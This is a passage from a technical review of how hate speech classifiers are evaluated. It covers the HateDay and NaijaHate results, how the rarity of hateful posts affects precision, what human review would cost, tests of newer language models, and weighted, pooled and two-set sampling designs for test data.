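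HateDay has 240,000 random tweets, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, the set of short template-based texts described earlier, which is available in six of the languages. Average precision across the classifiers was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

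Perspective did best in most of the samples. The table shows its average precision, with 95% margins of error for the random tweets.

| Sample | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 61.9 | – | 42.9 ± 5.8 |
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
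| United States | 52.9 | – | 12.3 ± 3.4 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | – | 9.1 ± 6.1 |
| Nigeria | 44.1 | – | 8.6 ± 6.5 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 ± 3.8 |

The English and US academic score appears as 58.9 elsewhere in the same paper, and Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish.

No classifier reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples. The highest F1 was 0.47, for India. NaijaXLM-T's best F1 on NaijaHate's random tweets was lower, at 0.395.

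Two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, generally scored lower than the trained classifiers, but average precision puts them at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues prompted each model three times to classify a tweet as hateful or not, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That allows only four possible scores for 20,000 tweets, so the models could not finely rank the tweets most likely to be hateful. GPT-3.5 had a similar disadvantage in NaijaHate, where each tweet's score came from five answers.

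### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Average precision depends on how common hateful posts are, so the fall from 87.2% or 40% to 9.4% doesn't by itself show that classifiers handle real posts badly. A program that scores posts at random has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which would be about 28%, 50% and 0.16% on NaijaHate's three test sets. mDeBERTaV3 scored 29.2%, 49.6% and 0.2%, so it had learned essentially nothing, yet its score fell by a factor of more than 200 between the second set and the third.

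NaijaHate's figures on human review allow a rough estimate of precision for a classifier that works. The top 1% of random tweets by score contained 60% of the hateful ones, and the top 10% contained 76%. Precision equals recall times prevalence, divided by the share of tweets flagged. With a prevalence of 0.16%, precision in the top 1% was about 10% (0.60 × 0.0016 / 0.01), and the false-positive rate was about 0.9%. If half of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have given a precision of 98.5%.

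Repeating this calculation at every point in the ranking gives an estimate of average precision for other shares of hate speech. The next table assumes that recall rises linearly between the two published points and that the figures describe NaijaXLM-T.

| Test set | Hateful share | Predicted from random tweets | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | about 28% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Top-scored | 50% | 89% | 89.3% |

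The predictions are very close to the measured scores, so the rarity of hate speech could account for nearly all of the drop. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the random sample has only 49 hateful tweets, which gives the 60% recall figure a margin of error of about 14 points.

The three sets could also match even if their tweets differ in difficulty, since two differences between them could cancel out. The harmless tweets in the top-scored set are probably harder to classify than those in the random sample, because 22% of the top-scored set is offensive, compared with 1.6% of the random sample. But the hateful tweets are probably harder to classify in the random sample, where about 94% of them contain none of the words used to search for training data, compared with 71% in the top-scored set.

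HateDay's results support the same conclusion. For most of its samples, the top 1% of tweets by score contained 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets, and the top 10% contained 70% to 90%. If 31% of the tweets had been hateful, which *NAIJAHATE* gives as the typical share in English datasets, the same rankings would have produced an average precision of roughly 70% to 85%. That is well above the scores on the academic datasets, including Perspective's. The French results show this without any modelling, since Perspective scored nearly as well on random French tweets as on the academic data, although under 2% of the random tweets were hateful.

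The best classifiers seem to separate hateful from harmless posts at least as well in random tweets as in academic datasets. Academic datasets often contain harmless posts that came up in searches for abuse, and combining several datasets mixes different definitions of hate. The estimate for HateDay is crude because the share of hateful posts in its academic datasets probably varies by language.

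The low scores still matter to a platform because most of the tweets the classifier flags are harmless. But the scores alone can't show that the test data contains kinds of hate speech the classifier wasn't trained on, and better training data may improve precision less than the drop in scores suggests.

### Offensive posts and missing targets

Tonneau and colleagues give two other reasons for the low scores. First, classifiers confuse offensive posts with hateful ones. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive, and offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in the Arabic, English, Portuguese, US and Kenyan data. At that average share, removing every offensive tweet from the top 50 would multiply precision by only about 1.5. Second, classifiers gave high scores to some neutral tweets, which made up the remaining false positives. Some of these quoted hate speech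 to question it, and others were replies that might have been hateful in a context the annotators could not see.

The other reason is that the groups people attack on Twitter differ from those that researchers study. Political, racial and gender groups were among the most common targets in HateDay. In eight of the twelve samples, political hate made up a much larger share of hate than it does in academic datasets. Gender-based hate often made up a larger share too, while religious hate made up a smaller one.

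Using a word list can greatly change which groups appear to be targeted most. *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (2021) sorted hateful posts from Twitter and Gab by the terms they contained and found that most were associated with disability or gender. In HateDay, disability was too rare to have its own category. The likely explanation, as with the word lists discussed earlier, is that people use such terms as general insults.

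The classifiers' mistakes fit the idea that hate speech against unfamiliar targets is harder to detect. Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1%. Political targets were overrepresented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples and gender in seven, while religion was underrepresented in ten and race in eight. Annotators were also more likely to have disagreed about the missed tweets.

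Across samples, average precision was higher when the mix of targets in academic datasets more closely matched the mix in random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Average precision had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data, which suggests that the choice of data matters more than the amount.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the correlation. With twelve samples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The alignment measure also counts datasets rather than posts, so a large dataset has no more influence than a small one. Average precision also rises with prevalence. Across the seven samples for which HateDay gives exact prevalence figures, the correlation between prevalence and the best classifier's average precision is about 0.75. India has both the most hate speech and the highest score, so it strongly affects that figure.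 A better test would compare recall for each target within one language, where prevalence can't affect the result.

### What human review would cost

If most flags are wrong, a platform can have human reviewers check them before removing anything. The share of tweets they must read is recall times prevalence, divided by precision. In HateDay, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or about 19,300 a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At an average prevalence of 0.7%, roughly one in 18 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful.

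NaijaHate gives a more encouraging figure for a smaller community. Reviewing 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hateful tweets. Raising that to 76% would take ten times as much work.

In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost using cautious assumptions, with three moderators checking each tweet and each moderator reading 100 tweets an hour. At that rate, reviewing 5.1 million English tweets a day would take about 19,000 people working eight-hour shifts. They estimated that if moderators started with high-scoring tweets that were already getting attention, they could prevent 80% of engagement with hate speech in the eight languages for 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue (95% range 1.5% to 4.5%). With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, they could prevent 24.5% of that engagement.

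The classifiers are useful for moderation despite their low precision. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so moderators who read those first would find hateful tweets far faster than by reading at random. For this purpose, recall at a fixed amount of review is more informative than F1.

### Newer models

The classifiers in NaijaHate and HateDay date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, using a prompt with a definition of hate speech and examples. On random tweets, the model reached high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may partly explain the low precision, because it included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech and listed disability and serious disease as protected characteristics. Twitter's policy, as the annotators applied it, was narrower,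 so some of the model's false positives could have been correct under the prompt.

Newer models do much better on clear cases. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several open-weight models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. In detecting rudeness, the models had recall of 95% to 98% and false-positive rates of 4% to 9%. If a model had the same error rates for hate speech at a prevalence of 0.7%, its precision would be only about 7% to 15%. The test also included only posts on which Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers agreed, so it left out the ambiguous posts that classifiers in HateDay missed most often.

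Classifiers do worse when the test includes less obvious comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had language models score 60,668 online comments for toxicity, then set each model's threshold so that it flagged 7.5% of them, the same share as the reference labels. Recall and precision, which are equal under this rule, were about 38% for Anthropic's Sonnet, the best model tested, and 30% for OLMo-2, the weakest. Sonnet's false-positive rate was 5%, which would give a precision of about 5% at a prevalence of 0.7%. A higher threshold would improve precision but miss even more toxic comments. The models' scores may also reflect a different definition of toxicity from the one used by the people who wrote the reference labels.

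*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tested Bluesky's moderation service in actual use. Human annotators agreed with the label on 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful (precision). In 1,000 random posts from 2025, the service had caught only 22.2% of the harmful ones (recall). A study of labelled posts alone would not have shown how many harmful posts the service missed. These figures cover all kinds of harm, including pornography and threats, so recall for hate speech could be higher or lower. The precision figure comes from a sample spread over nine categories of harm, so it may differ from the precision across all of Bluesky's labels.

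Together, these tests suggest that low precision on rare hate speech isn't just a weakness of older models. But none of them gives average precision for a 2026 model on random hate speech, so they don't show how much the newest models have improved at ranking posts.

### Too few hateful posts to compare groups

Kenya's random sample in HateDay had only 31 hateful tweets. If a classifier found 80% of them, the margin of error for its recall would be about 14 percentage points, even before splitting the tweets by target group. India's sample had the most hateful tweets, at 430, although that would be 2.2% of its tweets, not the reported 1.7%. Even in the 2026 study, which had 30,000 tweets per sample, the English sample had only 58 hateful tweets and the Portuguese sample had 32.

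Disability shows the problem most clearly. HateDay puts it under "Other", together with caste, age, occupation and social class. If one hateful tweet in a hundred attacked disabled people, as assumed earlier, the twelve samples would contain only about 17 such tweets in total. The 2026 study's list of protected groups doesn't mention disability. A classifier could miss every attack on disabled people, and its average precision on either dataset would hardly change.

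## Can one evaluation measure both group coverage and real-world performance?

A single labelled sample can measure both group coverage and real-world performance if the evaluator picks more posts about rare groups, records each post's chance of selection and corrects for it. This is an old technique from survey statistics, and it works well for common groups. For rare groups, it cannot measure attacks that the search for posts missed, and two separate test sets are usually better.

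### What random sampling costs

If 0.7% of posts are hateful and 1% of those attack disabled people, as assumed earlier, finding 100 such attacks requires labelling about 1.4 million posts. The table uses the price that Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, about 51 cents per tweet for labels from three crowd workers. The second column gives the 95% range for a classifier that catches 80% of the attacks in the sample.

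| Attacks on the group | Plausible range for recall | Random posts to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 430,000 | $220,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 1.4 million | $730,000 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 5.7 million | $2.9 million |

Comparing groups takes more posts than measuring one. With 100 attacks on each of two groups, a difference in recall of up to about 11 points could be due to chance. With 400 on each, a difference of up to about 5.5 points still could be. One random sample can cover every group at once, so its size depends on how many posts it takes to find enough attacks on the rarest group.

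Language models have made labelling much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. A similar system could label 1.4 million posts in a day or two. But if it wrongly marked 0.1% of them as attacks on disabled people, it would produce about 1,400 false positives alongside the 100 real attacks.

People could check those 1,500 posts for under $1,000, but they would not see the attacks the model missed, and other classifiers probably miss many of the same ones. Suppose the labelling model misses ten of the 100 attacks, and the classifier under test misses the same ten plus ten more. The classifier's true recall is 80%, but the evaluator would measure 89% (80 of 90).

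### Sampling unevenly and weighting back

Suppose a platform has a million posts, and a filter marks 20,000 of them as likely hateful. The evaluator labels 2,000 of the marked posts and 2,000 of the unmarked ones, then runs the classifier being tested on them.

| | Likely hateful | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Posts labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 490 |
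| Hateful posts found | 400 | 6 |
| Hateful posts the classifier catches | 360 | 3 |

The sample has 406 hateful posts, compared with about 28 in a random sample of the same size. It is also 10% hateful, far above the platform's true share. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general correction for samples like this, which divides each item's value by its probability of selection:

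*estimated total = sum over sampled items of (value / probability of selection)*

A post with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for 10 posts, and one with a 1 in 490 chance stands for 490. The estimated number of hateful posts is therefore 400 × 10 + 6 × 490 = 6,940, a prevalence of 0.69%.

The same weights apply to recall. The classifier catches 363 of the 406 labelled hateful posts, or 89%. After weighting, it catches an estimated 3,600 + 1,470 = 5,070 of the 6,940 hateful posts, or 73%. The unweighted figure is too high because nearly all the labelled hateful posts came from the filter, and the classifier catches 90% of those but only half of the others.

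Weighting changes precision too. If the classifier also flags 200 harmless posts from the likely part and ten from the rest, its unweighted precision is 63%. With weighting, the false positives come to 2,000 + 4,900 = 6,900, and precision falls to 42%.

The method works even with a poor filter, as long as every post has some chance of selection. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give each item its own probability of selection, based on its views and a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that items with very low scores can still enter the sample. Over a year of daily use, the share of violating items in the samples was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. When they made the scores less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%.

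Pinterest also uses each daily sample to estimate violations by country and by the age of the content, without labelling more content. An evaluator could do the same for target groups if annotators record who each post is about.

### How much depends on six posts

In the example, the six hateful posts from outside the filter are 1.5% of the labelled hateful posts but 42% of the estimated total. If the classifier had caught two of the six instead of three, its weighted recall would be 66%, and if it had caught four, it would be 80%. Allowing for chance in both parts of the sample, the true recall could be between about 53% and 87%. An evaluator who treated the 406 posts as an ordinary random sample would report a range of 86% to 92%, which doesn't include the weighted estimate.

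Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in legal searches, where lawyers must hand over the relevant documents from a large collection. To estimate a search's recall, they check one sample of the documents it retrieved and another of those it did not. In simulations of such cases, 95% intervals from the ordinary formula for a proportion contained the true recall only 70% of the time. Intervals from a common alternative contained it 86% of the time, and for one real search that method gave an impossible upper limit of 107%.

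Webber recommends using a beta-binomial distribution to work out which totals of relevant documents are plausible in each part. The evaluator then draws a total for each part thousands of times, calculates recall each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time.

Even a good interval doesn't correct the estimate. In one example from the paper, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve, so recall is 25%. Checking 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents gives an average estimate of 31%. About one time in twenty, the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents and estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that this overestimation gives people who test their own systems a reason to check fewer documents.

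The evaluator can improve the estimate by labelling more posts from outside the filter. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) suggests Neyman allocation as one option for estimating prevalence. This method divides the labels according to each part's size and how much the labels within it vary. In the example, it would assign about 520 labels to the likely part and 3,480 to the rest.

| Design, 4,000 labels | Expected hateful posts | Margin of error for prevalence |
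|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 28 | 0.26 points |
| 2,000 from each part | 406 | 0.24 points |
| Neyman allocation | 114 | 0.19 points |

Finding many more hateful posts barely improves the prevalence estimate in this case, because most of the uncertainty comes from the posts outside the filter. Relying too heavily on the filter can make the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive use of risk scores produced intervals nearly three times as wide as moderate use did. The best sample for measuring recall for each group therefore differs from the best sample for estimating prevalence, because the first needs many hateful posts and the second needs many posts that look harmless.

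More advanced methods choose posts to suit a particular metric. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) adjusts the selection probabilities as labels come in, to improve the estimate of that metric as much as possible. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a related method for rare categories when the budget allows only a few labels. Both reduce the number of labels needed, but a sample chosen to measure one classifier's F1 could be inefficient for comparing recall across ten groups.

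### Where weighting fails for rare groups

At the rates assumed above, a million posts contain only about 70 attacks on disabled people, so the evaluator needs a bigger pool, such as ten million posts, which would contain about 700. Suppose a filter for hateful mentions of disability selects 4,000 of them, including 420 of the attacks. Labelling 1,000 of these would yield about 105 attacks, with far less work than labelling 1.4 million random posts.

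The other 280 attacks are scattered among nearly ten million posts. An evaluator who labelled 10,000 of those posts would most likely find no attacks. That result would be consistent with anything from zero to about 3,000 attacks outside the filter, compared with 420 inside it. The evaluator would have a decent estimate of recall for attacks that the filter can find, but would know almost nothing about recall for the rest, which are probably the harder ones, such as attacks that use coded language or never name the group.

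Most released corpora cannot be reweighted to represent the platform they came from. A keyword search excludes every post without the keywords, and weighting the selected posts cannot make up for the missing ones. Even when every post had some chance of being selected, reweighting requires that the creators recorded the selection probabilities.

Weighting can restore the corpus's original proportions in an equal-cell sample. In the invented corpus of 10,000 posts, each of the 100 sampled hateful posts about race would get a weight of 12, because the corpus contains 1,200 such posts. Weighting every cell this way would restore the corpus's 27% hateful share, but that share does not measure how common hate speech is on a platform.

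### Pooling

Researchers who test search engines have long faced a similar shortage, because only a few documents in a large collection are relevant to any query. Their usual solution is pooling: they run many different search systems, combine the documents that each one ranks highly, and have people judge only those. Rahman and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech in four steps:

1. They collected random tweets from May and June 2017. After they removed retweets, duplicates and tweets with links, 13.6 million in English remained.
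2. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets, which gave them 25 models.
3. They kept every tweet that at least one model scored above a set threshold.
4. They drew a random sample from the tweets they had kept, and three crowd workers labelled each one.

They used a threshold and a random draw because the highest-scoring tweets contained a narrower range of hate. They labelled 4,999 tweets using their final instructions, then discarded 274 because the workers' answers were inconsistent. The resulting dataset is 14.12% hateful, many times the share in a random sample.

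Pooling can find hateful posts that contain no known hate words, which a keyword search would miss. Rahman and colleagues measure this with a score they call relative coverage:

*relative coverage = 100 × hateful posts without hate words / hateful posts with them*

Their dataset scores 14.60%, which means about 12.7% of its hateful posts contain no word from the list. The best earlier dataset in their comparison combined keyword searches with random sampling and scored 10.40%, which means about 9.4% of its hateful posts contain no listed word. Pooling therefore improved this share by only about three percentage points. The word list is also very broad, since 64% of the harmless tweets in their test split contain a word from it.

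The test split has just 15 hateful tweets without hate words. BERT, the best of three classifiers, caught four of them (27%), compared with 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contain hate words (55%). With so few tweets, the true recall on those without hate words could be anywhere from 11% to 52%.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the drop in F1, from 0.48 on tweets with hate words to 0.27 on tweets without them. About half of that drop comes from class mix, because 19% of the test tweets with hate words are hateful, compared with 5% of those without. But BERT's false-positive rate was much lower on tweets without hate words, at 4% compared with 17%.

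Annotators could see a tweet only if at least one of the 25 models in the pool scored it highly. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold, or a pool of few or similar models, leaves out some hate speech. Many of the models probably missed the same kinds of hate speech, because at least four of the five training datasets came from keyword searches.

The researchers could easily have made the dataset far more useful for estimating real-world performance by also labelling a random sample of the tweets below the threshold and recording both sampling rates. The pool would then have served as the "likely hateful" part of a weighted design.

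Pooling doesn't balance target groups either. Religion, ideology and race each account for about a fifth of the hateful tweets (roughly 130), and disability isn't a named category. For another 86 hateful tweets, the three workers each chose a different target. An evaluator could build a separate pool for each group, but the models would still need to detect attacks on that group.

Pooled test sets can also be biased towards the models used to build them, because hateful posts that only other models would detect never enter the set. NaijaHate's pooled set reduces this risk by including the highest-scoring tweets from each of the ten classifiers it was made to compare.

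### Using two test sets

The alternative is to use two samples. A test set balanced across target groups measures recall and the false-positive rate for each group, while a representative sample from the platform measures precision and moderators' workload.

The representative part of the evaluation can be cheap. The evaluator can measure workload without any labels by running the classifier on a million random posts and counting how many it flags. Measuring precision requires labels only for a random sample of the flagged posts. If a tenth of the flags are correct, 500 labels give precision to within about 2.6 percentage points and cost around $255 at the price Rahman and colleagues paid. Adjusting precision from a balanced test set of 800 posts is less accurate, with a range of 7% to 16% in the earlier example, and requires assuming that the platform's harmless posts resemble those in the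 test set.

Combining the two sets is harder because calculating overall recall on the platform requires knowing what share of the hate there targets each group, and random samples contain too little hate to estimate those shares precisely. Suppose that five of the 49 hateful tweets in NaijaHate's random sample had attacked disabled people. The true share could then be between 4% and 22%. In the earlier comparison of two invented models, model A had the higher overall recall when attacks on disabled people made up less than about 11% of hateful posts, and model B did when they made up more. The range includes 11%, so an evaluator could not tell from the random sample which model would catch more hate speech on the platform.

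Prevalence estimates also depend on what stays the same from one dataset to another. Wu and Resnick distinguish two assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them. One is that hateful and harmless posts each keep the same distribution of classifier scores, so recall and the false-positive rate don't change. The other is that a post with a given score always has the same chance of being hateful.

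A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags about 5.5% of posts when 0.7% are hateful. Suppose it flags 6% a year later. If recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same, then:

*prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)*

This gives (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1.33%, so hate speech has nearly doubled. If flagged and unflagged posts are instead each as likely to be hateful as before, prevalence is only 0.75%. Wu and Resnick found the same pattern in general: assuming that score distributions are stable exaggerates a change in the classifier's output, while assuming that scores keep the same meaning understates it. The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

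False-positive rates from a group-balanced set are especially unsafe to combine with platform data, because most posts on a platform mention none of the groups. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts about the groups but only 0.7% of harmless posts overall. It would flag about 1.3% of all posts, and using that share with the 5% rate in the formula gives an impossible prevalence of minus 5%.

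Using the same definition and annotators for the balanced set and the random sample removes one source of disagreement between them. The evaluator can also compare recall on the balanced set with recall on the few hateful posts in the random sample. With 49 hateful posts, the margin of error is about 11 points, so this comparison would reveal only a large discrepancy. Such a discrepancy would be a clear warning against combining the results.

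### Which design suits which purpose

| Purpose | Most useful test | Main scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | Equal-group set, plus identical sentences with the group's name changed | Recall and false-positive rate for each group |
| Choosing a model | Equal-group set and random posts from the platform | Recall for each group, and overall recall at an affordable workload |
| Deployment | Random posts from the platform, with a labelled sample of the flagged ones | Precision and number of flags at the planned threshold |
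| Estimating prevalence | Random or unequal sample with known probabilities | Weighted share of hateful posts |

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that an evaluator should first decide on the goal. They distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a specific hypothesis and must account for everything else that could affect performance. They consider most well-known evaluations by group to be exploratory. Most balanced hate speech tests are exploratory too, because the groups' posts differ in source and difficulty. Swapping names in identical sentences comes closer to a confirmatory test, but it addresses a narrower question.

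Relying on any one public dataset to choose a model is risky. Zhang and colleagues compared four detectors on four datasets and found that good results on one often did not carry over to another. Even for Detoxify, one of the steadier detectors, F1 differed by 11.9 points between its best and worst datasets. The best protection is to test models on a sample from the platform where the chosen one will run.

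A prevalence study doesn't need a balanced set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) uses both people and a classifier to identify comments that break widely shared norms, then estimates the overall rate by bootstrapping (recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data).

Researchers disagree about which kind of test should be the default. Tonneau and colleagues urge others to evaluate classifiers in the settings where people will use them, because the classifiers they tested scored much higher on academic datasets than on random tweets. Brabec and Machlica also favored realistic tests in 2018 but conceded that a realistic test set is often unachievable, since one for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would need about 10,000 healthy examples for every patient.

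The argument for balanced test sets is that representative ones cannot be used to measure performance on rare groups at any realistic cost. In the NaijaHate paper, for example, Tonneau and colleagues leave measuring performance for each target group to future work.

Representative data matters most for measuring precision and workload, which depend on the full variety of harmless posts on a platform. It matters less for recall, which doesn't depend on how rare hate speech is. A random sample may contain only two or three attacks on a group, so an audit that used only random posts would have to leave out the groups that most need it. For recall by group, a balanced set with several hundred attacks per group is more informative, even if its posts are somewhat less realistic.

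### What a paper should report

Calling a test set "balanced" or "representative" tells readers very little on its own. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) recommends that anyone who calls a sample representative should name the population it came from, its purpose and the sampling method. It also quotes a question from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a standard set of questions for dataset makers, which asks for the sampling strategy and any specific probabilities. For a hate speech test set, a paper should give at least:

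- The number of distinct posts in each cell, both in the source corpus and in the final test set. Readers can then see which groups have too few posts for a reliable comparison.
- Each post's source and probability of selection. If some posts had no chance of selection, for example because they lacked a keyword, the paper should say so.
- The rule for posts that attack several groups, and how many posts it affects.
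- The number of posts the classifier flagged in each cell, and the threshold. With these counts, readers can calculate recall and false-positive rates with their margins of error, and estimate precision for any prevalence.
- Scores before and after balancing. A paper that gave only one set of scores could hide a reversal like the one between models A and B.
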